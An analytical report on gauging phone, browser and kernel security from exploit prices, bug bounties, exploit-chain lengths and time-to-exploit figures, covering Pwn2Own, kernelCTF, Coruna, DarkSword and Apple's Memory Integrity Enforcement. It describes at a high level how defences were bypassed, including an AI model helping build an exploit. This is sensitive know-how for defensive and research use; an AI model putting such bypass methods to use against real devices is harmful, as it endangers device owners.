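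Several years without entries are stronger evidence of security than one, provided the reasons for staying away change from year to year. No one has hacked an iPhone at Pwn2Own since 2018, and the 2026 contest listed no attempts on it, compared with four on the Pixel for the same prize. This is reasonable evidence that the iPhone is harder to hack than the Pixel. But some reasons for staying away can persist, since Crowdfense offers up to $2 million more for an iPhone chain than for an Android one, and a team with a standing contract to supply iPhone exploits to an agency has the same reason to skip the contest every October.

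## Bug bounties that set a price on each layer of defence

A bug bounty is a software vendor's standing offer to pay people who report flaws in its products. Researchers can report at any time, without competing for a limited number of places or demonstrating the flaw on stage, which removes some of the reasons a capable team might skip Pwn2Own. A broker's customers want access and pay for whatever provides it, but a vendor wants to fix flaws, so it can pay for the defeat of one named defence even if that alone would not get anyone into a phone.

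These bounties are very close in form to the standing reward that Schechter proposed. But outsiders see fewer failed attempts than at Pwn2Own, and the defender sets the price.

### Apple's steps from web page to phone

Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since it opened its public programme in 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each. Rules that took effect in November 2025 set rewards for successive stages of the browser attack in the earlier iPhone example. A researcher who runs code in the part of Safari that draws pages and then escapes the sandbox can earn up to $300,000. The maximum rises to $1 million if the chain then runs unsigned code with arbitrary entitlements, meaning software Apple has not approved, with any permissions the attacker wants.

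Apple pays proportionally less for parts of a chain that don't link up, so the $700,000 difference includes a premium for making the parts work together, on top of any price for the phone's inner defences.

The size of a bounty also depends on which attacks Apple most wants reported. Apple raised its maximum for a one-click chain from $250,000 to $1 million, and for a zero-click chain from $1 million to $2 million. If these sums tracked difficulty, one-click attacks would have become four times as hard and zero-click attacks twice as hard. Apple's simpler explanation was that it was raising rewards for remote attacks and cutting them for attacks it rarely sees in practice.

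Apple linked the new awards to hardening. It said that Memory Integrity Enforcement, a memory protection in the iPhone 17, and other defences had made exploits much harder to develop, and that it wanted to encourage advanced research "despite the increased difficulty". A vendor that must pay more to keep researchers interested has probably made their work harder. But Apple also promoted the awards as the industry's highest. Bonuses for flaws in test versions of its software, or for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional stricter setting, can take the total above $5 million, the bottom of Crowdfense's price range for iPhone exploits. A company competing with brokers for researchers would have reason to raise its rewards even if its phones had not changed.

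### Chrome's reward for one memory protection

Chrome's bug bounty offers a separate reward for defeating MiraclePtr, a defence against use-after-free flaws. These flaws occur when a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it, which lets an attacker put their own data there in the meantime. MiraclePtr overwrites the released memory with a fixed pattern and prevents its reuse while a protected pointer still refers to it, so the bug remains but is much less useful to an attacker.

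In July 2024 Google was offering $100,115, but only for the first MiraclePtr bypass. A researcher known as Micky earned that reward, the highest Chrome paid in 2024. In August Google raised the offer to $250,128, according to SecurityWeek, and no longer limited it to the first bypass. Google pays the rate in force when a report arrives, so Micky very probably reported the bypass before the increase. The reward therefore rose by 150% in the same year that a researcher beat the defence for $100,115. Google's fix may have made the next bypass more expensive, but the higher reward doesn't measure by how much.

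SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Micky also earned Chrome's top regular reward of $250,000 in 2025, for a flaw in the system that Chrome's processes use to communicate. If Micky had studied another browser instead, both rewards might have gone unclaimed for longer, and Chrome would have looked more secure.

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* require proof that MiraclePtr was active. Chrome's test build must label the flaw as protected, and the entrant must then control either a write to memory or which instruction runs next in the released version. The proof is needed because an exploit that uses an unprotected pointer would not test MiraclePtr.

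Google's rewards for escaping the V8 sandbox isolate a single layer even more cleanly. V8 is the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and its sandbox is meant to contain memory errors. Google gives entrants a test interface that can already read and write inside the sandbox, so they don't need to find a V8 flaw first. It pays $5,000 for corrupting memory outside the sandbox and $20,000 for a controlled write there. Google has also run v8CTF, a separate programme for complete V8 exploits. Researchers have claimed the sandbox rewards, and Google does not yet consider the V8 sandbox a full security boundary. The MiraclePtr reward is more than 12 times the $20,000 reward, which fits the view that MiraclePtr is the stronger defence, but Google set both amounts.

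Changes in definitions also affect the record of payouts. Since Chrome 128, Google has treated a use-after-free that MiraclePtr protects as a stability problem, not a security bug, and pays nothing for it unless the researcher gets past the protection. The number of rewarded Chrome flaws can therefore fall even if researchers find just as many. Mozilla made a similar change for Firefox. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves the top reward for attacks that take over the browser's unsandboxed parent process. Mozilla also planned to sandbox the graphics process on every operating system, after which graphics flaws would no longer count as full escapes. A resulting drop in top-tier reports would partly reflect real hardening.

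In spring 2026 Google cut its ordinary Chrome rewards, some of them to a tenth of their earlier level, because AI tools had produced a surge of submissions. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* puts the new base reward for a memory flaw at $500. Google kept the $250,000 maximum for a full chain and the MiraclePtr bonus, and raised its top Android reward from $1 million to $1.5 million. It expected to pay more in total than its record $17.1 million of 2025. The cuts are consistent with a fall in the cost of finding ordinary bugs, which would help attackers and so be bad for Chrome's users. They also reflect Google's ability to explain and fix bugs with its own tools, which makes a researcher's long report less valuable but doesn't help attackers.

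### Linux kernels with and without extra defences

kernelCTF pays people who take control of a Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most servers. Entrants attack a machine that Google runs and prove success by stealing a "flag", a secret that only someone with full control can read.

Google began paying for such exploits in 2020. Google (2021) tripled the rewards, to a maximum of $50,337, for at least three months. In 2022 it raised the maximum to about $91,000 and then to $133,337. With the last increase, Google (2022) added a kernel with experimental mitigations and an extra $21,000 for beating it. Google expected these defences to hinder 9 of the 10 vulnerabilities and 10 of the 13 exploits it had received in the past year.

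That forecast applied to exploits whose authors had never seen the new defences. When researchers could adapt, some got through within ten months. Google (2023) reported in June that every submission that beat the new defences had used a flaw in io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, but did not say how many there were. About 60% of all the past year's submissions had used io_uring, so Google restricted it in its own products. That restriction would have blocked every flaw used to beat the new defences.

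The programme then took its present name and adopted three targets. The table follows Google's rules from when Linux 6.1 was the newest long-term version. The 2023 maximums come from *One shot, Triple kill*, a talk by Kim, Lee and Yun.

| Target | Kernel | Experimental mitigations | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | Newest long-term version, replaced every 2–4 weeks | No | $71,337 |
| Mitigation | An older 6.1 version, replaced rarely | Yes | $21,000 |
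| COS | Versions that Google uses in its cloud | No | $21,000 |

This is the closest any bounty comes to a controlled comparison, because the organiser and the task are the same for each target and a researcher can try one vulnerability against all of them. If researchers could exploit a bug on the LTS kernel but not on the mitigation kernel, the extra defences would be the most likely reason.

Differences between the targets still confound the comparison. The mitigation kernel stays on an old version so that more publicly fixed bugs still work on it. Some features that are useful to attackers, including io_uring, are available on COS but switched off on LTS. The rewards also differ, and a researcher with time for only one exploit will usually prefer the target that pays $71,337.

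Even a complete count of wins would not give a success rate, because failed attempts leave no record. Google pays only the first submission against each LTS version, and a new version comes out every two to four weeks, so there can be only about 13 to 26 paid wins a year. That count might barely change even if ten times as many people could break the target.

The exploits researchers have described show that the mitigations did not keep attackers out for long. The talk by Kim and colleagues covers the first submission to beat all three targets with one vulnerability, which was already public. Zer0Con's *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024), a conference abstract, reports nearly 40 flags captured through nftables, the kernel's network filter. Its speakers also offered ways to bypass the mitigation kernel's three memory defences. In 2025 a single zero-day beat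 every target and earned $82,000, according to a write-up listed in *CVE-2023-52927*, a Telegram digest. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes another exploit that defeated two of the three defences.

One of those defences spreads the kernel's data at random among several memory pools. A single success could be a lucky guess, so Google accepts only exploits that succeed at least 70% of the time. This is stricter than Pwn2Own's test, which allows three tries, but Dowd put the reliability of a saleable exploit above 95%.

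The rewards also put a rough ceiling on what the mitigations add to an attacker's cost, which price lists for whole chains cannot do. A team that has already beaten the LTS kernel can earn at most $21,000 more by adapting its exploit to the mitigation kernel. If teams keep doing so, the extra work probably costs them less than that. But researchers also enter for publicity or for conference material, so some may do $40,000 of work for a $21,000 reward.

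Some wins reflect slow patching more than weak defences. OtterSec's *OtterRoot* describes how a researcher watched the kernel's public code for new bug fixes, then beat the LTS target with a flaw that someone else had found and developers had already fixed. The Zer0Con speakers exploited a flaw whose fix had been missing from the stable kernels for more than eight months. Attackers are now using AI tools as well. According to Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026), a pipeline built on language models discovered the flaw behind a $10,500 win.

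Two studies of kernel defences come nearer to holding the attack constant. *SoK* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 public exploits with 51 defences and judged 31 of the defences bypassable or obsolete. Of the 68 exploits applicable to a defence that shuffles the order in which the kernel hands out memory, 66 could get round it. Of the 70 applicable to KCFI, which checks that the kernel calls only functions of the expected type, 4 could. KCFI is probably the stronger defence, but exploits written for kernels without KCFI did not need to get round it. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents built partly on kernelCTF submissions, can be run with or without randomisation of the kernel's location in memory, so the same agent can attack the same bug under both conditions.

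### What an unclaimed reward is worth

Gatekeeper checks software on Macs, and Apple now offers $100,000 for a complete bypass that needs no action by the user. It offers $1 million for broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts. Apple says nobody has ever demonstrated either. Supporters of the argument from unclaimed rewards would say these defences must cost more than the rewards to break.

In the economics section's notation, a working attack costs a team *a*/*q* on average. Suppose the vendor offers a bounty of *R*, and the team could sell the attack elsewhere for *V*. A team that knows about the offer and trusts it will claim it if *R* is greater than both *a*/*q* and *V*. If nobody claims it, then for each such team either the attack costs more than *R*, which would be evidence that the defence is strong, or someone else pays more than *R*, which would not.

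For iPhone chains, other buyers very likely pay more than the bounty. Apple pays up to $1 million for a one-click chain, while Crowdfense advertises several times that for iPhone chains, so Apple's reward could go unclaimed even if a chain cost only $600,000 to build. Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* acknowledges that brokers may pay more, but warns that their money comes with "strings attached", such as silence and the chance that buyers will use the bug against activists. Google also does not reward bugs that a researcher has passed to a broker, so researchers must choose between the two markets.

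For a mitigation, *V* includes the value of reusing the bypass. Suppose a way past MiraclePtr saves an exploit company $60,000 on each of its next five Chrome exploits. The company gains $300,000 by keeping the bypass secret, more than Google's $250,128 reward. Claiming the reward would end those savings, because Google would fix the weakness and normally publish the report 14 weeks later. kernelCTF entrants must publish their exploit code to receive any reward.

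Gatekeeper bypasses have fewer obvious rival buyers among intelligence agencies, so the lack of claims may be stronger evidence in this case. But Apple received no qualifying report when the reward was lower, which can't support a minimum price of $100,000, the new reward.

Qualifying for a bounty takes work that an attacker could skip. A kernelCTF entrant with a zero-day must steal the flag, report the bug to the kernel's maintainers, wait for a fix and then document the exploit. Google waits at least 30 days after the vulnerability becomes public before paying, which gives others time to install the fix. Another entrant may also claim the target first, and a one-in-three risk of that would reduce a $21,000 reward to an expected $14,000 before other costs. The rules also exclude some capable people, since Google does not pay Chrome researchers in Russia or in territories under sanctions.

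An unclaimed target can be vulnerable to a known attack. In *Patch-Gapping the Google Container-Optimized OS for $0*, h0mbre describes finding a kernel fix and then discovering that one of the COS targets still lacked it. Another entrant had already exploited the same bug as a zero-day, but that COS target was still unclaimed because of the timing of submissions and updates.

Hu and colleagues face a similar problem with defences that no public exploit has beaten. They count one such defence, which protects the kernel's stack, as effective, although their data leaves out exploits by governments and criminals. They argue that public researchers have already found many of the methods those attackers use. That is a fair reason to trust the list of known methods, but someone may have kept another method secret.

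Apple's Target Flags could make it easier to tell why a top reward goes unclaimed. The flags are markers inside Apple's operating systems that researchers capture to prove how much control an exploit has gained, such as reading and writing memory or running code. Apple can confirm a flag and the size of the award before it releases a fix. Google's kvmCTF, a programme for software that runs virtual machines, also sets rewards by level of control, from up to $10,000 for a limited memory read to $250,000 for a full escape from the virtual machine, according to SecurityWeek. If Apple published how often researchers reach each level, outsiders could see whether people are trying and where they get stuck. Fifty captures of the lower flags and none of the highest would be much better evidence of strong defences than a million-dollar reward that nobody is known to have tried for.

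## How many bugs a full compromise needs

Demand affects the number of bugs in a working exploit chain much less than it affects prices. A price can double because a new buyer arrives, or a bounty because a vendor wants more reports, but an attacker needs a second bug only because some defence keeps the first from giving access to the rest of the device. Longer chains should therefore be better evidence of hardening than higher prices, if people count bugs consistently and see a representative sample of the chains in use.

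### The barrier behind each bug

The browser attack in the first section had three steps. It broke into the part of Safari that draws web pages, escaped the sandbox, and broke into the kernel. In *The History of iOS Exploits*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki divide a current attack into up to six steps. Both work for iVerify, which sells phone security software.

The attacker first uses a memory error to read and change the memory of Safari's rendering process. On older iPhones, that was often enough to run their own code in the process. iPhones with the A12 chip (2018) or later use pointer authentication codes, which usually take another bug to bypass. The attacker then needs a sandbox escape, followed by a kernel bug that gives access to other apps' data.

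An attacker who also wants to run an ordinary program that Apple has not signed faces two more barriers. The first is the kernel's own pointer authentication. The second is a layer that stops the phone from running unsigned code even when the attacker can change the kernel's memory. Apple calls this layer the Page Protection Layer on older chips and the Secure Page Table Monitor on the A15 and later.

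### Counting the chains

Dino Dai Zovi's winning attack at the first Pwn2Own, in 2007, used a single flaw in the QuickTime media software that Safari loaded. In 2016 the security company Lookout and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, caught NSO Group's Pegasus spyware using three zero-days, one in Safari's engine and two in the kernel. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky reported Operation Triangulation, a zero-click iMessage attack that used four zero-days. The attackers used one of them, a Safari flaw, only after they already controlled the phone, so three might have been enough.

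In March 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group published its analysis of two exploit kits, packages that choose an exploit chain to suit the phone visiting a web page. *Coruna* (2026) describes five full chains with 23 exploits, for iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023. *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7 that uses six vulnerabilities, three of which were used as zero-days.

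| Attack | Made public | Published count | What the source counts | Bugs or exploits one device meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook at Pwn2Own | 2007 | 1 | Flaws | 1 |
| Pegasus | 2016 | 3 | Zero-days | 3 |
| Operation Triangulation | 2023 | 4 | Zero-days | 4 |
| Coruna | March 2026 | 23 | Exploits, by code name and iOS version | 4 or 5 |
| DarkSword | March 2026 | 6 | Vulnerabilities with a CVE number | 5 |

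Coruna's published count is about four times DarkSword's, but the two counts were made differently, so the ratio doesn't measure how much harder Coruna was to build. For Coruna, Google counted 23 exploits, one for each code name the developers used. Three of these are versions of a single pointer authentication bypass for different iOS releases, and 11 have no CVE number. For DarkSword, Google counted CVE numbers, a method that would give 12 for Coruna. Google also says its analysis of Coruna is unfinished and that some of the CVE matches may change.

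The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts only the listed items an attacker needs against one phone. Two of DarkSword's six vulnerabilities are alternatives, one for iOS versions older than 18.6 and one for newer versions, so an attack on any one phone uses five. In Google's table for Coruna, an attack uses five exploits on iOS 13, four on iOS 14, five on iOS 16.5 and four on iOS 17.2.

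The number of bugs needed rose from one to three between 2007 and 2016, reached four or five for phones running 2019 software, and has stayed there since, although Apple has kept improving its defences. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, iOS 15 gave the kernel a memory allocator that makes many memory errors harder to use, and iOS 17 gave apps a similar one. These allocators make existing steps harder without adding a new one, and improvements of that kind barely change the number of bugs an attacker needs.

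Attackers also look for ways to avoid defenses. DarkSword's developers wrote the entire attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, so they never had to run unsigned code. That let them skip the Page Protection Layer and its successor, which Coruna's developers had to defeat. The kit still had to escape two sandboxes, because Safari handles graphics in a separate process with its own restrictions. The attackers gave up little by using only JavaScript, since they wanted to copy messages, passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and then leave. The Hacker News reported that Lookout found the kit copied the data within minutes and then deleted its traces.

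An attacker can also skip the separate sandbox escape if the kernel bug can be exploited from inside the browser's sandbox. Google's table lists no separate escape for iOS 14 or iOS 17.2, which suggests that the kernel exploits for those versions worked this way. The 2016 Pegasus chain also went straight from the browser to the kernel. A sandbox that holds against everything except kernel exploits is real progress, but a single kernel bug that can be exploited from inside it cancels that progress.

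The phrase "three used as zero-days" also makes the attacks sound worse than they were, going by Google's own labels. A chain works only if every exploit in it works, and the two DarkSword flaws in the iOS kernel were not zero-days when Google saw attackers use them. Help Net Security's *DarkSword* dates Apple's fix for both to November 2025, the month Google first observed the kit. If the labels are right, none of the attacks Google saw would have worked on a fully updated phone. The developers may well have used the chain earlier, when all of its flaws were still unpatched.

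### What a long chain costs to keep

Dowd said that a chain of five exploits needs more upkeep than a chain of three. A simple model shows how much more. Suppose that Apple fixes each bug after 12 months on average, that it fixes each one independently of the others, and that an old bug is no more likely to be fixed next month than a new one. Each bug then has about a one-in-twelve chance of dying in any month. A chain of *n* bugs dies with the first of them, and its average life in months is

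*T* = 12/*n*

A single bug lasts 12 months, a chain of three lasts 4, and a chain of five lasts 2.4.

The 12-month figure is an assumption, but it appears to be close, judging by the Coruna exploit kit. The kit's five browser exploits cover successive versions of iOS, from the release of iOS 13 in September 2019 to Apple's fix for the last of the five flaws in January 2024. That is 52 months, or about 10 months per exploit. The developers may have written some of the exploits for versions that were already old, in which case the bugs were useful for less time.

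When a fix breaks one link in a chain, the seller can replace that link and keep the others, so long chains cost much less to maintain than they would if every fix forced the seller to start again. Suppose each link costs $300,000 to find and make reliable, and fixes break a five-link chain five times a year on average. Replacing the broken link each time costs $1.5 million a year, whereas rebuilding the whole chain, at $1.5 million each time, would cost $7.5 million.

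A seller's yearly cost depends on both the length of the chain and whether he can reuse the surviving links. With *n* links at a cost of *c* each, he spends *nc* a year if he can reuse them and *n*²*c* if he can't. Going from three links to five raises the yearly cost by 67% in the first case and by 178% in the second.

In the model's terms, DarkSword's developers paid for one new link in their exploit chain and reused the other four. In early November 2025 the group attacking Saudi users had only one browser exploit, for a flaw that Apple had fixed in July. Within days the group had a second, for phones on iOS 18.6, and later that month a version adjusted for iOS 18.7. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the sandbox escapes and the kernel exploit stayed the same throughout.

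However, real fixes are not independent. Apple fixed DarkSword's six flaws in four rounds of updates, two of which fixed two flaws each. Grouped fixes break a chain less often than the formula predicts, but each break costs more to repair. Discovery is worse for the seller, because a researcher who catches the whole chain can report every flaw at once. Google reported DarkSword's vulnerabilities to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed them all by February 2026. An exploit for the boot ROM flaw in the A12 and A13 chips needs no such repairs, because Apple cannot patch that flaw.

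### Apple's test of Memory Integrity Enforcement

In September 2025, Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement, a defence that directly targets memory reuse. Built into the iPhone 17 and later models, it combines the newer allocators with hardware checks. The phone gives each small block of memory a secret tag, and a program can access the block only with a request that carries the matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a program that runs past the end of one block causes a mismatch. The phone also changes the tag when it reuses a block, which catches requests that rely on the old tag. After a mismatch, the system can shut the program down.

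Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. It tried to rebuild known exploit chains against the new defence. Because attackers would adapt, it also tried the recent vulnerabilities it thought most likely to survive. Apple charts six real chains and the steps at which the defence stops each one. The team could not restore any of them, even by swapping in new bugs, although it says memory errors are usually interchangeable. It also says that breaking one step often makes most of the other components useless. If that is correct, the seller's yearly bill moves from *nc* towards *n*²*c*, and a chain of the same length becomes several times as expensive to maintain.

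This is better evidence than vendors usually publish, because it comes close to the test proposed in the first section. The chains had worked on real phones, and Apple changed mainly the defence. But Apple chose the chains and the attackers, and it describes their work only as "substantial effort", without giving hours. Google's forecast for its experimental kernel defences also rested largely on old exploits, and researchers soon bypassed the defences.

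Outside evidence was at first consistent with Apple's claims. *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*, by the forensic-tool company Elcomsoft, reports that the company's software for copying data off a device works on older chips but fails on the A19 and M5, the first chips with the new defence. A tool built on older methods would be expected to fail there, and its failure doesn't show how a new attack would fare.

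A researcher at Calif, a small security company, found two bugs in macOS on 25 April 2026, and by 1 May the team had an exploit that gained full control of an M5 Mac with a new defence switched on. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview helped to find the bugs and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, but getting past the defence still needed human experts.

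The result doesn't contradict Apple's test, which concerned existing chains and a selection of other bugs. The exploit covers only the final stage of an attack. It starts from an ordinary account on the computer, so a remote attacker would still need a way in and probably a sandbox escape. Calif used two bugs for this stage, while DarkSword used one kernel bug on phones without the defence. The defence therefore looks like a modest obstacle when measured by bug count, but getting past it took a very strong team with an AI model about five days, using bugs the team called especially powerful.

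In July, after Apple had released fixes, Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026) published the two bugs in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* and invited others to exploit them before Calif revealed its own method. Because every team would start from the same bugs, the time each took would mostly reflect the difficulty of the defence and the team's skill, which would make it a better measure of a mitigation than any count of bugs.

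Calif then moved on to phones. On 16 October 2026 it demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro that bypassed Memory Integrity Enforcement and survived a restart, and a week later it jailbroke the new iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. Apple released iOS 27.2 on 26 October, which fixed most of the flaws involved, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. *iPhone Duo взломали в день старта продаж* (2026) reports that the team again used AI but gave no details. In November Calif showed that the same model could be compromised in Lockdown Mode, although the victim had to accept a malicious PDF sent over AirDrop, according to Appleosophy's *Can Lockdown Mode still protect your iPhone?* (2026).

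These demonstrations came about 13 months after the first phones with the defence. They show that the defence can be beaten on an iPhone, but not how much it adds to the price of an attack. Menow's *Un iPhone 18 Pro sous iOS 27.0.1 conserve son jailbreak après redémarrage* points out that the October demonstration doesn't prove that a stranger could take over any such phone remotely. Calif has not published the number of bugs it used or the hours it spent, so the chain that would be most informative about current iPhones can't be included in the table yet.

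### Chains that change hands

Many attackers never pay to build or repair an exploit chain. Google Threat Intelligence Group first saw parts of Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit, in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group used the same exploits on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year a Chinese criminal group was running the full kit on fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it infected any vulnerable iPhone that visited and searched it for wallet passwords. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these groups but suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

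DarkSword spread similarly, to a group targeting Saudi users, to customers of the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense, and to the same suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. The Russian group seems to have understood its purchase poorly. A Russian comment in its code says, in effect, that if a certain setting is still needed, the code should just set it. Google concluded that the group didn't know whether the later stages needed the setting. Lookout also noted that the group hadn't tried to disguise the code, and thought it might lack strong engineers.

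The prices these groups paid are not public. Copying a finished kit costs almost nothing, so a seller who has already recovered his investment can sell copies for very little. Raising the number of bugs an attacker needs from three to five makes the chain more expensive for the first buyer but may not change the price for the third. In 2025, Apple said that the only attacks it saw on iPhones at this level came from mercenary spyware. Within months, criminals were using one of these chains on anyone who opened a malicious web page.

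They could do so because an old chain keeps working on old software. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had already patched every Coruna flaw by the time Google saw the kit in use. But Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki put the share of devices running iOS 17.3 or older at 5%, and found that a quarter were not on iOS 26 seven months after its release. The 2.4 months in the upkeep model don't apply to those devices, because their owners haven't installed the fix that would break the chain.

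Researchers also see only the chains that someone catches. Apple gives security companies no tool for monitoring iPhones at scale, so most discoveries depend on slow forensic work, and iVerify says both Coruna and DarkSword were found because the people using them were careless. More careful attackers may have chains with fewer, stronger bugs, or longer chains for the newest phones. Even when an attack is caught, researchers may learn of only one of its bugs. In September 2026 Apple patched a flaw in the iPhone's graphics code that attackers may have used against particular people, but it has not disclosed whether they combined it with other flaws, according to Digital Trends' *Apple patched an iPhone flaw attackers may already have exploited*.

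The caught chains stay in use after experts have counted their bugs. In October 2026, eight months after Apple fixed the last DarkSword flaw, Mendes (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover new DarkSword spyware variant affecting unpatched iPhones* that iVerify had found a new variant of the malware.

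## Time-to-exploit and counts of zero-days found in use

Updating promptly protects an iPhone against most users of a second-hand kit like DarkSword, but not against attackers who start before the fix comes out. The usual measure of whether the attack or the patch came first is time-to-exploit, the number of days from the patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw. If attackers first use a flaw ten days before the patch, its time-to-exploit is −10.

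The best-known figures come from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins. Its average time-to-exploit for flaws from 2018 and 2019 was 63 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimated an average of −7 days for 2025. The average depends on which flaws Mandiant includes and how it dates them, as well as on how fast attackers work, so a drop of ten weeks in about seven years doesn't necessarily mean that defenders have lost that much time.

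### What goes into the average

Mandiant measures time-to-exploit from the release of the patch, not from the day the flaw became public. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) found in *Think Fast* that vendors released the patch on the day of disclosure in 59% of the 2018–19 cases. The average gap between disclosure and patch was about nine days, partly because Microsoft took five months to fix one Windows flaw.

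Mandiant includes zero-days in every edition whose make-up is known, and the averages for 2024 and 2025 could not be negative without them. In the table, the figures up to 2022 come from Metrick and colleagues and from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. The 2023 figures come from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the 2024 average comes from its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

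| Flaws from | Average time-to-exploit | Exploited flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

Mandiant selected the samples differently. The 2018–19 sample included flaws that attackers exploited during the period, whatever their age. Two of them had catalogue numbers from 2010 and 2012, and Mandiant first saw attackers use them in 2019. A flaw first exploited nine years after its patch adds about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws, so two such flaws could account for the whole 63-day average, though Mandiant may have left them out of the calculation. The 2021–22 and 2023 samples cover only flaws disclosed in those years, so older flaws can't raise their averages.

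Time-to-exploit is also hard to measure for flaws without a patch, because there is no patch date to count from. The 2021–22 sample contained seven, and Mandiant treated each as if the vendor had patched it at the end of the year. These results are censored, meaning that measurement ended before a patch appeared and only a bound is known. According to Duo, the average would have been 20 days instead of 32 without these assumed dates. Fewer than 3% of the flaws could therefore move the average by 12 days, as much as it had fallen since the previous edition. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) notes that Mandiant's definition of a zero-day for 2023 excluded products that vendors no longer support.

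The date of first exploitation is uncertain too. When a victim or researcher says only that an attack happened in "Q2 2023", Mandiant assumes the latest plausible date, which can be almost three months too late. Better forensic work therefore lowers the average time-to-exploit. Google's investigators found that criminals were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations, by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. They also found suspicious activity from 10 July. If that activity was part of the same attack, the flaw's time-to-exploit drops by another 30 days, although the attackers did nothing differently. CPO Magazine suggested that the 2023 figures may also partly reflect defenders discovering how early attacks had always begun.

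### A lower average without faster attackers

Suppose attackers hit half of all exploited flaws 20 days before the patch and the other half 20 days after it. The average is 0. The next year they hit 70% of them 20 days before and 30% of them 20 days after, so the average is

0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 20 = −8

The average time-to-exploit has fallen by eight days because attackers have used more zero-days, not because anyone has become quicker at turning a published flaw into an attack.

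Something like this happened between 2021–22 and 2023, when the share of zero-days rose from 62% to 70% and the average time-to-exploit fell from 32 days to 5. How much the change in mix contributed depends on the separate averages for zero-days and n-days. For example, if attackers used the zero-days of 2021–22 an average of 20 days before the patch, they must have used the n-days an average of about 118 days after it to produce the overall average of 32. The change in mix would then explain about 11 days of the 27-day fall.

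The rest would have to come from n-days, and there is some evidence that attackers got faster at exploiting them. Of the 93 n-days in the 2021–22 sample, attackers exploited 29 within a month of the patch and 23 only after six months. For 2023, CPO Magazine reports that they exploited 56% of the 41 n-days within a month and only two after six months. Part of the difference may come from how long Mandiant waited before publishing. When it published the 2023 figures in October 2024, the newest flaws were ten months old, whereas the oldest in the earlier sample had had more than two and a half years to be exploited. Leaving out everything exploited after six months removes most of this bias, and the share exploited within a month then rises from 41% to 59%. That is a real acceleration if it holds up, but the second figure is based on only 39 flaws.

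The previous drop, from 44 days to 32, seems to have had a different cause. Mandiant thought that attackers might even have become slightly slower to exploit n-days, and the share of zero-days had barely changed. The average must then have fallen mainly because the first attack on a typical zero-day came longer before its patch. That gap grows when attackers stay hidden for longer or when vendors take longer to write the fix, so slower patching lowers the average just as faster attacks do. Vendors patched 101 of the 153 zero-days of 2021–22 within a week of the first known attack and took more than a month to patch 23% of them.

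People also misread a negative average. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), a chart on a personal website, takes negative values to mean that attackers exploit the median exploited flaw before its patch. But that was already true in 2018–19, when the average was 63 days, because more than half of the flaws in the sample were zero-days. It has been true for as long as Mandiant has published the figures. The changes are in how many flaws attackers first exploit long after the patch, and in how long before the patch they exploit the others.

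### Counting from disclosure

The security company Rapid7 counts from the day a flaw becomes public. If a vendor announces a flaw on the 1st of the month, attackers first use it on the 5th, and the vendor patches it on the 10th, Rapid7 would record 4 days and Mandiant −5. Rapid7's figures are easier to compare over time because it publishes shares and medians, which a few very old flaws barely affect.

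In Rapid7's data for 2022, attackers exploited 56% of the flaws within seven days of disclosure. TechTarget reports this as a 12% rise over 2021 and an 87% rise over 2020, which puts the earlier shares at about 50% and 30%. The median time to exploitation in 2022 was one day. But according to Rapid7's *2024 Attack Intelligence Report* (2024), the median has been under 10 days in every yearly dataset since the company began tracking it. So while Mandiant's average fell by more than a month over roughly the same period, the typical flaw in Rapid7's collection was exploited within days throughout.

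Two other measures depend only on whether the attack came before the flaw was known. According to xm4ch1ne, CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report found that attackers hit 42% of exploited vulnerabilities before public disclosure. Mandiant's figure for 2023 is much higher, at 70%, partly because Mandiant also counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it after disclosure but before the patch. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) rank vulnerabilities by how often attackers use them. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes their finding that most of the top exploited flaws of 2023 began as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. This ranking reflects harm better than an average that gives a flaw used once the same weight as a flaw used ten thousand times, because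 it concentrates on the flaws attackers used most.

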